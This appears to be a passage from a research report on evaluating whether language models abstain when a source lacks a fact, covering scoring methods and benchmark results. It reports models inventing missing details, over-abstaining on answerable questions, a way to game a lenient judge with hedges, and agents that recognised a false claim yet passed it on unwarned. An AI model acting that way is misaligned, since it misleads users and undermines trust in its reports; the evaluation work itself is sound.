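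κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

GPT-4o-mini abstained on about half of the unanswerable questions, so chance agreement would be about 0.5 and κ about 0.68.

In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge reported an abstention and the person did not. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues accept this bias, arguing that it doesn't systematically favour any model. Their check can't establish that, because all 100 responses came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge. The check also left out answerable questions, where the same bias would look like over-abstention.

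### How the definition changes the result

Suppose a maths problem is cut down to its final question: how much does a woman make each day at the farmers' market? A model replies, "Assuming she sells nine eggs at $2 each, she makes $18." *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge prompt that lists "making assumptions" among the signs of abstention, so this reply would count as abstaining. The over-searching study's prompt comes from the same original but lacks that phrase, so the reply would probably count as an answer there.

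The two studies tested different models on different questions, so comparing their abstention rates wouldn't show how much the phrase matters. For summaries, the stricter reading is better, because "Assuming the owner lost the full purchase price, the fire cost £2 million" still gives the reader an unsupported figure.

Caveats cause a similar problem. Under the original prompt, an approximate answer with a disclaimer counts as an abstention when the answer changes over time. The over-searching version adds that a model which expresses doubt but still answers has not abstained. Yet it keeps the general rule that an answer fails to count as an abstention only if it lacks sufficient caveats, so a judge could classify "the article does not say, but it came to about £2 million" either way. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses a simpler test,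 whether the model attempted to answer, and under that test the £2 million example is an answer.

The rules for grading answerable items have to be consistent with the rules for judging abstention. The over-searching study grades answers with a separate prompt, which counts "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as a correct answer about Barack Obama's children. If a lenient judge also accepted "but I'm not sure" as abstention, a model could add those words to every answer and get credit on both halves of a pair without distinguishing the answerable item from the unanswerable one.

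Scorers must also decide whether to count premise denial as abstention. In premise denial, the model rejects the question's assumption instead of saying that it doesn't know. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that retrieve documents, premise denials made up 32.4% of responses to unanswerable questions without retrieval and 13.8% with one round of retrieval. The choice of rule could therefore change the measured abstention rate without retrieval by 32 points. In a summary, "the treaty had no name" should not count as abstention, because it is itself a claim that the passage doesn't support.

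### A verdict on one fact

The *AbstentionBench* prompt allows for only two kinds of response, those that express uncertainty and those that answer the question directly. If the question is what the damage cost, the summary "Fire destroyed a warehouse and damaged a record shop" does neither. The judge still has to reply "Yes" or "No", so it must group this summary either with those that say the source doesn't give the cost or with those that give a figure.

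Graders should therefore judge a summary on one named fact at a time, using at least four classes: supported answer, explicit abstention, silence, and unsupported answer.

One way to reach this verdict is to split the work between the judge and a program. The judge receives the question and the summary, and copies out any answer the summary gives and any statement that the source doesn't answer the question. The program then compares the answer with the answer key for that version of the source. The judge does not see which version the summariser received, so that information can't bias what it copies out.

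The program also needs a rule for summaries that give an answer but also say the source does not contain it. For the incomplete source, it should normally count these as unsupported answers and record the caveat separately. A figure that the summary attributes to another source could have its own category.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write reference explanations of why the problems in one of their maths datasets were unanswerable. Matched pairs make the answer key simpler to write, because whoever removed a single fact from the source already knows what is missing.

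Other methods, including the reader model, give only part of this verdict. A claim-by-claim entailment check splits the summary into claims and tests whether the source supports each one. Here is what each method would probably return for summaries of the incomplete fire report.

| Summary's treatment of the cost | Yes-or-no judge | Entailment check | Reader model | One-fact verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
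| "The damage cost £2 million." | No | Flags the figure | "£2 million" | Unsupported answer |
| "The article gives no figure for the damage." | Yes | May pass or flag the sentence | "Unanswerable" | Explicit abstention |
| Doesn't mention the cost | Neither reply fits | Finds nothing to flag | "Unanswerable" | Silence |
| "The article gives no figure, but the damage cost £2 million." | Depends on the prompt | Flags the figure | "£2 million" | Unsupported answer |

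Like the question-based faithfulness measures, the entailment check can catch invented details that the tester didn't anticipate, but it can't detect when a summary omits a point. It may also mishandle a sentence saying that the article doesn't give a particular figure. Such a sentence is true only if the figure appears nowhere in the source, so the check has to cover the whole text, not just the most similar passage.

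Running the reader model on summaries of both versions shows whether the answer disappears when the fact is removed, but not whether the summary mentions that the fact is missing.

### Why confidence is a poor substitute

Measuring a model's confidence, for instance from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, is a poor substitute for using judges, because a reader of the summary sees only the text. A model may assign a low probability to "£2 million" and write it anyway, or assign a high one because the source gives that figure as the price of the warehouse. Averaging the probabilities over a 20-sentence summary also reveals little about any one figure.

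Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, separates doubt about whether an answer is correct from doubt about whether the question has an answer at all. He gave five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters a balanced sample of questions from SelfAware and sorted the results into correct answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions. For each question, he recorded the model's confidence in its answer and its hidden state, the internal numbers it had computed from the question. He then trained a simple classifier to predict answerability from the hidden state.

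These are the average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0 is roughly average.

| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates correct answers from the rest but barely distinguishes wrong answers from unanswerable questions, so a tester who took low confidence to mean that a question was unanswerable would confuse the two. The hidden-state score separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones but barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Wagner also trained a version of the score without any wrongly answered questions, and it still grouped those questions with the answerable ones, so the pattern doesn't simply come from the training labels.

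Across the five models, classifiers based on confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions with scores of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers based on the hidden state scored 0.97 to 0.99. But much of that success came from the dataset, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from its answerable ones in topic and vocabulary. A classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.87.

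Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. The word-based classifier fell to 0.59 and the hidden-state classifiers to 0.69–0.73. Confidence was close to useless, at 0.50–0.58. The internal signal seems real but much weaker than the SelfAware figures suggest.

Asking Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false assumption didn't help it tell which questions had one. It objected to 74% of questions with a false premise and 57% of sound ones. When Wagner gave this instruction only for questions with a low hidden-state score, the model objected to 42% of questions with a false premise and 14% of sound ones.

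He also tested a rule that allows an answer only if both the confidence and the answerability score are high enough. It has separate limits for two kinds of error:

- R_U = unanswerable questions that the system answers / all unanswerable questions
- R_W = wrong answers that the system gives / all wrong answers it would give if it never abstained

For Llama 3.1 8B, the rule kept 12 of 16 correct answers while meeting both limits, compared with 5 of 16 for a threshold on confidence alone. With so few answers, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The limit on R_W was also loose, because it allowed the system to give half of its wrong answers.

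SelfAware and CREPE questions come without a source, so these results don't show whether hidden states encode that a passage lacks a particular fact. Matched pairs would be a good test, because the question's wording stays the same. Even a perfect internal signal would only show that the model could have detected the gap, so the tester would still have to read the summary to see whether the model reported it.

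### Scores for answering and abstaining

Once every output has a verdict, the tester can calculate the usual scores, which count each output as either an answer or an abstention.

| Item | Right answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | r | w | o |
| Unanswerable | not possible | u | a |

With n items in total, the scores are:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
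| Abstention precision | P = a / (a + o) |
| Abstention recall | R = a / (a + u) |
| Abstention F1 | 2PR / (P + R) = 2a / (2a + o + u) |
| Over-abstention rate | o / (r + w + o) |
| Difference in abstention rates | a / (a + u) − o / (r + w + o) |
| Coverage | (r + w + u) / n |
| Accuracy on answered items | r / (r + w + u) |
| Overall accuracy | (r + a) / n |
| Pair accuracy | pairs with both halves right / all pairs |

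Silent summaries fit neither category, so the tester should report their share separately.

Wen and colleagues define recall differently from the table, dividing a by w + u + a, so a wrong answer to an answerable question counts as a missed abstention. That makes sense if a model should abstain whenever it would be wrong. The table's formula is better for a test of whether the source settles the question, because it covers only items whose source leaves the question open.

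Over-abstention can discard good answers. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that when the prompt included an example of an unanswerable question, the models declined 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to these questions had an average overlap with the reference of 0.701, compared with 0.745 for the questions they still answered, so the models were not just declining questions they had answered poorly.

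Pair accuracy gives credit only if the model answers correctly from the complete source and abstains on the incomplete one. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, calls this "dual accuracy". The over-searching study uses the same name for a weaker measure, which reports accuracy on answerable items and the abstention rate on unanswerable ones side by side. Two models can match on both of these figures and still differ in pair accuracy, because one model's correct answers and correct abstentions may fall in the same pairs more often than the other's.

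### A worked example with three models

Here are invented results for three models on 100 matched pairs. One model always abstains and one never does. The third, the discriminating model, usually answers when the source is complete and abstains on just over half of the incomplete sources.

| Model | r | w | o | u | a | Pairs with both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
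| Never abstains | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Discriminates | 75 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 55 | 45 |

The ranking depends on the score.

| Score | Always abstains | Never abstains | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention precision | 50% | Undefined | 73% |
| Abstention recall | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| Abstention F1 | 67% | 0% | 63% |
| Over-abstention rate (lower is better) | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Difference in abstention rates | 0 points | 0 points | 35 points |
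| Coverage | 0% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on answered items | Undefined | 45% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 45% | 65% |
| Pair accuracy | 0% | 0% | 45% |

A model that always abstains scores best on recall and even on F1, which many people would expect to balance the two kinds of error. A model that never abstains scores best on coverage and over-abstention. Both models score zero on the difference in abstention rates and on pair accuracy, because neither changes its behaviour when the fact is missing.

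Pair accuracy still needs a baseline. Suppose a model abstains at random half the time, and 90% of its answers to answerable items are correct. On average, it will get both halves right in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 22.5% of pairs without detecting whether the source settles the answer. The expected difference between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable items is zero, so reporting that difference alongside pair accuracy helps reveal that it abstains at random.

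Mislabelled items also limit pair accuracy. Xie, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Pro check 50 science questions whose context had been removed, and it judged seven still answerable. If the judge was right about all seven, a perfect reader would reach a pair accuracy of only 86%.

### Why the class balance matters

The invented test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable items. If 90% were answerable and each model behaved as before, the model that never abstains would have the highest overall accuracy, at 81%, compared with 73% for the discriminating model and 10% for the one that always abstains. If only 10% were answerable, the model that always abstains would score highest, at 90%, followed by the discriminating model at 57% and the one that never abstains at 9%.

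When a test has far more answerable than unanswerable items, overall accuracy can show almost nothing about abstention. *SanSi* (2026) introduces a model for choosing among fixed options, and only 382 of its 10,027 test items (3.8%) are unanswerable. Moving the threshold for abstention changed overall accuracy by at most 0.7 points. It had more effect on how often the model committed to an answer on the unanswerable items, which the researchers also report.

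Overall accuracy is hard to interpret even when a test set has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the score for always abstaining on SQuAD 2.0 showed. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) uses combined accuracy on test sets that are half unanswerable. On the full version of MuSiQue, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 7.2% of the answerable questions correctly. Even if it identified every unanswerable question, its combined accuracy would be about 53.6%, barely above the 50% for always abstaining.

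Precision also depends on the balance of questions. Wagner writes that selective prompting roughly triples the precision of Llama's objections to false premises, but on his equal sample the share of objections that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. The ratio of justified to unjustified objections reached three, but it started at 1.3. Only about a quarter of questions in CREPE as a whole have a false premise. With that mix and the same behaviour, precision would rise from 30% to 50%.

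The over-abstention rate, recall and the difference between the two abstention rates don't depend on the mix of the two kinds of item, because each rate uses only one kind. A tester should report them along with the number of items of each kind, so that others can recalculate the remaining scores for a different mix.

### Testing whether a difference could be chance

Matched pairs also need a paired significance test, usually McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores pairs in which the model did the same thing both times and compares how many pairs changed in each direction.

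In the invented example, suppose the discriminating model's abstentions fall as follows.

| | Abstained on the incomplete source | Answered on the incomplete source |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on the complete source | 8 | 12 |
| Answered on the complete source | 47 | 33 |

The model abstained only on the incomplete source in 47 pairs and only on the complete one in 12. If the missing fact made no difference, these numbers should be about equal. With k and m for the two numbers, the test statistic is

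χ² = (k − m)² / (k + m) = (47 − 12)² / 59 ≈ 20.8.

A value this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. When few pairs change, the tester should use an exact version of the test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven.

The same test can compare two models on the same pairs. Suppose model A gets both halves right in 45 of 100 pairs and model B in 38. If A alone succeeds in 12 pairs and B alone in 5, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance. If A alone succeeds in 8 and B alone in 1, the gap is still seven pairs but the p-value is 0.04. Published scores of 45% and 38% can't distinguish these cases, which is a good reason to release the results for each pair.

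The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten pairs from one article may all fail for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than ten from different articles. Du and Hu allow at most three pairs per Wikipedia article in their set of 800 from SQuAD 2.0. A significant result also doesn't rule out a biased judge. If an "unanswerable" label makes the judge more likely to output "abstention", testing more pairs will make the false difference look more certain.

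## How often models decline when the document lacks the answer

Most published measurements of abstention come from question answering, where a model is asked about one fact and either answers or declines. These tests measure whether the model can tell that a text lacks the answer to a specific question. What it would write in a summary remains untested, but a model that misses the absence of a fact when asked about it directly is unlikely to notice it without being asked.

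### Questions about incomplete texts

AbstentionBench, the broadest of these tests, combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues grouped them by the reason for abstaining, such as a false premise, a matter of opinion, or an answer that nobody knows. Twelve of the datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue, BBQ and QASPER, test what they call underspecified context, where the accompanying text lacks a detail needed for the answer. For SQuAD 2.0, the model is prompted to use only the information in the passage.

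Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 across the 20 models when averaged over the datasets, with Qwen 2.5 32B the highest. The models include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama, so the results are for systems from about two years ago.

Recall varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. Some models were nearly perfect on a set of questions about unknowable matters, but recall was close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all information about the patient. MediQ's questions are multiple choice, which may make models more likely to pick a diagnosis even without that information.

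The paper reports recall by question type for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which abstained on 79% of questions whose answer nobody knows, 69% of those with an underspecified context and 53% of those with a false premise. Recognising that nobody knows which country will host the 2050 Olympics seems easier than recognising that a passage lacks a particular fact. The difficulty of the subject also matters. When the problem statement was missing, leaving only the final question, the same model abstained on 91% of grade-school maths problems but 53% of graduate-level science questions.

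Abstention recall changed little with model size. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.66 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. Abstention precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so the main error was answering when the model should have declined.

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt instructing the model to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to query underspecified questions instead of guessing. The prompt raised recall without much loss of precision. They doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but its effect shows that any measured abstention rate depends partly on the prompt.

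### Reasoning models

For AbstentionBench's best-known result, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions that developers had further trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
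| s1.1 32B, built on Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The reasoning versions answered slightly more questions correctly but abstained far less. Their recall was 20 percentage points lower in one comparison and 28 in the other, which averages to the 24% drop in the paper's headline figure. In many of the failures, the model made up the missing part of the problem and then solved it.

Two models are weak evidence about reasoning in general. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect. On the science questions, its recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high.

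*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* extends the comparison to newer open models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing. Across six pairs of models, abstention still fell further below accuracy on answerable questions in the reasoning versions than in the instruction-tuned versions. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose answers the researchers analysed.

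A likely cause is that this kind of training mostly rewards correct final answers to solvable problems. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the effect in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered average recall only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Recall on underspecified contexts fell more sharply at an earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect those examples included few questions with missing context.

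### One passage and several documents

Summarisers often work from more than one document. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested abstention with a single passage and with several documents, and found a large difference.

RefusalBench starts with questions that strong models could answer and introduces a flaw into the question or its context, using 176 written recipes that cover six kinds of uncertainty at three levels of severity. One example replaces "the East India Company" with "the company" in the question "When did the East India Company take control of India?" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage. At the lowest severity, a careful reader can see past the flaw, so the model should still answer. At the two higher levels, it should refuse.

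Four language models wrote the altered items, and an item was kept only if all four approved it. This left 1,600 single-passage items and 1,506 multi-document items, each set derived from 100 original questions. An expert checked 180 items from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the multi-document items.

Muhamed and colleagues evaluated more than 30 models and variants, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, the Claude 4 models, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova models. They prompted each model either to answer or to give a code for its reason for refusing. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%, but its accuracy was 36.1% on several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy on several documents, at 47.4%.

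Those scores are lower than the rates at which models declined, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as an error. For example, a question might ask for a city's average income when the passage gives only two people's salaries. With single passages, models declined about 94% of questions of this type, but they chose the intended code for a mismatch in the level of detail only 8% of the time. They usually reported missing information instead, a difference that would matter little to someone reading a summary.

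The share of flawed items that models answered anyway is therefore more useful here. These are averages across models.

| Flaw | Example | Answered with one passage | Answered with several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | 11.5% | 56.9% |
| Wrong level of detail | Two salaries, but a question about the city's average | 5.7% | 52.8% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12.3% | 44.2% |
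| Opinion or prediction | Which painting is more beautiful, given only their dimensions | 9.5% | 33.3% |
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be either of two | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| False premise | A question about a division that does not exist | 4.3% | 11.9% |

When the source lacked the information needed to answer, models still answered about one item in nine with a single passage but more than half with several documents, the highest multi-document rate for any flaw. Extra documents offer more names and numbers that a model can mistake for the answer. They also make it harder to be sure that the answer is really missing. The expert rejected about 12% of the multi-document items, and missing-information items were among the hardest for the models to write, so labelling errors could account for part of the increase. The single-passage and multi-document items also come from different datasets,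 so the number of documents isn't the only difference between them.

Models also often refused questions they should have answered. They answered 65.7% of the mildly flawed but answerable items with one passage and 54.1% of those with several documents. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Models would presumably refuse less often when given ordinary documents, because Muhamed and colleagues had planted a small flaw in each of these answerable items.

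Models that were less likely to answer when the source lacked the answer tended to be more likely to decline when the source contained it, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates on single passages. Much of the difference between models may therefore reflect how readily they decline rather than how well they distinguish complete sources from incomplete ones. More reasoning made little difference to how well Claude 4 Sonnet, the one model tested for this, answered or declined. Its refusal accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when it could spend up to 4,096 extra tokens on reasoning.

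### Newer models and radiology reports

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, from October 2026, covers more recent models and questions whose answers are missing for a more natural reason. Physicians wrote the questions after reading only the referral for a scan, not the radiologist's report, so some questions had no answer in the report. The test set has 614 questions about 104 reports, and 154 are unanswerable.

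Each of the 13 models had to either copy the shortest passage that answered the question or mark the question unanswerable. The table shows how eight of them did with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Unsupported answers to unanswerable questions | Over-abstention | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7% | 12.8% | 0.717 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.3% | 10.0% | 0.748 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 13.0% | 15.0% | 0.681 |
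| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 8.3% | 0.738 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2% | 5.7% | 0.714 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.9% | 9.6% | 0.701 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22.7% | 6.1% | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 0.676 |

Even the most cautious model gave an unsupported answer to more than one in ten unanswerable questions, although it had an explicit way to decline. Newer models weren't clearly safer. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest over-abstention rate of the 13 models but gave more unsupported answers than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference could be chance, since the plausible range for Opus 5 runs from 9% to 25%. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick is unlikely to be chance, even though their overall F1 scores, which combine finding the right words with knowing when to decline, are almost identical.

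The researchers then added two answerable worked examples to the prompt, and later an unanswerable one. The unanswerable example asked about gallstones in a patient who no longer had a gallbladder but did have a stone in the bile duct. After it was added, the models declined 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered, mostly well. They also stopped giving 73 unsupported answers, but gave 18 new unsupported ones.

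The example made the models more likely to decline but no better at judging when they should. They lost roughly three good answers for each unsupported answer removed, which is a poor trade. The effect also varied between models. Over-abstention rose in 12 of the 13, while unsupported answers fell in only seven, and LLaMA 4 Scout alone accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55 unsupported answers. When models did answer, their choice of words was as accurate as before.

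The experiment used only one unanswerable example, always placed third, so a different example might work better. The result is still a reason to be cautious about the common advice to show a model a sample abstention. A tester who adds one to a summarisation prompt should measure F, the rate at which the model wrongly reports that a complete source lacks the answer, before and after the change.

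In a more selective method, the researchers kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. They chose the threshold using half of the reports and tested it on the other half. Without examples in the prompt, this lowered the rate of unsupported answers by 4 percentage points on average and raised over-abstention by 1 point. But the method requires 13 model calls per question, and it mostly helped the models with the highest error rates.

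### Gaps that models detect but do not report

A model that answers an unanswerable question may still encode internally that the text lacks the answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models passages with questions that the passages didn't answer. A simple classifier could often detect from a model's hidden states that a question was unanswerable, even when the model went on to answer it. The models they tested are now old, but their experiments used questions about a supplied text, which Wagner's did not.

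When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty, because some doubts in the reasoning were missing from the final answers. Including the reasoning also lowered precision, because models such as s1.1, which often stop to reconsider, express doubts about answerable questions too.

The research on short reasoning found that models typically mentioned that information was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning. They then kept reasoning, sometimes estimating the missing number and calculating with the estimate. Their reasoning was at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. People spent about the same time on both.

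A summarisation model that invents a detail may still have detected that the source lacks the answer, but not learned to report this. That would make the problem easier to fix, because training a model to report a gap is easier than training it to detect one.

### Training models to abstain

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model both to decline and to identify what was missing. They began with Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, had it imitate sample responses, and then used reinforcement learning. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows:

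- On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1.
- On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. Any other response earned 0.

A second model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. Most of the reward depended on the explanation, so the model being trained could not get a high reward by repeating a stock phrase, as it could have if the reward had depended only on the label.

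The table shows the results on their main test, with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Over-abstention | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined and identified the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
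| Trained without the penalty for over-abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

The small model declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1 did, and it could usually explain why. Liang and colleagues conclude that training preserved its performance on answerable questions, which is true in comparison with the untrained model. But the third row suggests that teaching the model to abstain made it answer fewer of these questions correctly. When trained without any unanswerable questions, it answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, 10 points more than Abstain-R1, and hardly ever declined one.

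Some of the gain may also be specific to the test. Liang and colleagues built most of the test from the same AbstentionBench datasets as the sample responses used in training, and followed the same procedure. On Abstain-QA, which the model had not been trained on, it declined 40.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%.

The five prompt examples, one of them unanswerable, produced most of the improvement without any training. But with these examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model declined no more often than before, though it identified the missing information in 36.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 2.3%. So examples can teach a model how to word an abstention without changing how often it abstains. The wording is valuable in itself for summaries, because a note such as "the article gives no figure" has to name the missing fact.

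The work on short reasoning tried a different reward. Let n be the number of sentences in the model's reasoning and k the position of the first sentence that says information is missing. The reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k) / n.

A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains receives a reward of about 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences, and about 0.63 if it goes on for 40. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found little sign that models did this.

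In three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion, this reward shortened the reasoning by 44% on average and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 0.03. The average gain in abstention recall is 0.175 in the results section and 14.7% in the abstract. Either is a substantial improvement, but shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be essential to it. A reward for correct outcomes alone also improved abstention, while the reasoning about unanswerable questions stayed nearly as long, at 1,170 tokens compared with 1,261 before. The successful methods all included unanswerable questions in training and rewarded the model for declining them.

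### Withholding a whole summary

Research on abstention in summarisation itself has mostly examined whether to release a summary at all, rather than whether models decline when the document lacks the answer. In selective generation, a system scores its confidence in each summary and withholds those with the lowest scores. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They found that the probabilities a summariser assigned to its own words were a poor guide to summary quality when the source was unlike its training data, so they added a measure of how unusual the text was. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) compared ways of estimating a summariser's uncertainty in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*.

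The usual way to evaluate such a system is a quality-against-abstention curve. The tester ranks all summaries by confidence, withholds the least confident fraction α, and calculates

Q(α) = the average quality of the summaries that remain.

Suppose a model produces five summaries with quality scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, listed from most to least confident. Their average score is 0.68. Withholding the least confident one raises the average to 0.75, and withholding the two least confident raises it to 0.83. If confidence were unrelated to quality, the average would stay roughly the same as more summaries were withheld.

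A rising curve helps in deciding which summaries an editor should check, but it doesn't show how the model handles a missing fact. A summary of the warehouse fire might be accurate except for an invented cost of £2 million. Selective generation can only release or withhold the whole summary. It can't remove the figure or add a note that the article doesn't give one, and it will release the summary if the model is confident in the invented figure.

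The answer rate on the hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, a search software company, also doesn't show whether a model abstains when the source lacks the answer. It is the share of documents for which a model produced a summary instead of refusing or returning nothing usable. A model can have an answer rate of 100% whether it invents a missing cost in every summary or always notes that the cost is missing. The rate is useful for checking that a model didn't achieve a low hallucination score by refusing the difficult documents. A low rate may instead come from safety filters, so it shouldn't count as evidence that a model recognises incomplete sources.

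### Summaries based on other summaries

AI agents now often ask another model to summarise a document, then work from the summary without seeing the original. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that summary is wrong. They asked 14 models to summarise three named documents, chosen from a set of 30 research papers and 15 nineteenth-century novels. For each document, the model could call a sub-agent that returned a five-sentence summary.

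The researchers had planted errors in those sentences. In some, they replaced a main claim, for example by saying that the Transformer, a neural network design known for using attention, uses convolution. In others, they kept the true claims and added a false one.

On average, the agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases when it replaced a true one and in 27.3% when it was added. For replacements, the rates ranged from 22.5% for Gemma 4 31B to 61.4% for the smaller Gemma 4 12B. In their written reasoning across the study's tasks, some agents questioned what they had received and even stated the correct answer, but then passed on the false one and rarely warned the user.

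These figures measure an agent's trust in an intermediary, which overlaps only partly with abstention. The agent has read only the sub-agent's summary, which supports the false claim, although the original document does not. An agent that repeats the claim is therefore faithful to the text it has read.

The other 60% of cases aren't necessarily successes. An agent that condenses three reports into one may drop the false claim for lack of space, correct it from memory, or warn that it looks wrong, and all three outcomes count the same in the adoption rate.

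Memory seems to have played a part. Agents repeated false claims more often about papers published after their training data ended than about older papers, which may have been in that data. Resisting false claims this way has a drawback, because a model that overrides its source with more accurate information from memory is also likely to supply the 1937 treaty's real name when the passage omits it.

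Yang and colleagues also had agents answer questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report, and the agents adopted the false claim in 94.7% of cases, more than twice the rate in the summaries. The comparison is loose because the documents and errors were different. But the gap is consistent with how the tasks work, since an agent can leave the false claim out of a summary but may have to use it to answer a question. Telling agents to verify what their tools returned reduced adoption without much harm to accuracy when the returns were correct.

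### What faithfulness ratings miss

The best recent evidence on summary quality suggests that an ordinary faithfulness score cannot substitute for a test with missing facts. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets. Human raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human summaries on coherence.

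Even if a model closed that gap completely, it would still be unclear how it treats missing facts. "Fire damaged a warehouse" and "Fire damaged a warehouse; the article gives no figure for the cost" are both entirely faithful, so both deserve a 5, even though the first silently omits the cost and the second explicitly abstains. An invented figure would lower the score, but perhaps not by much in a long summary with many accurate sentences. If the sources in a dataset seldom leave an important question open, a model also gets few chances to make this mistake.

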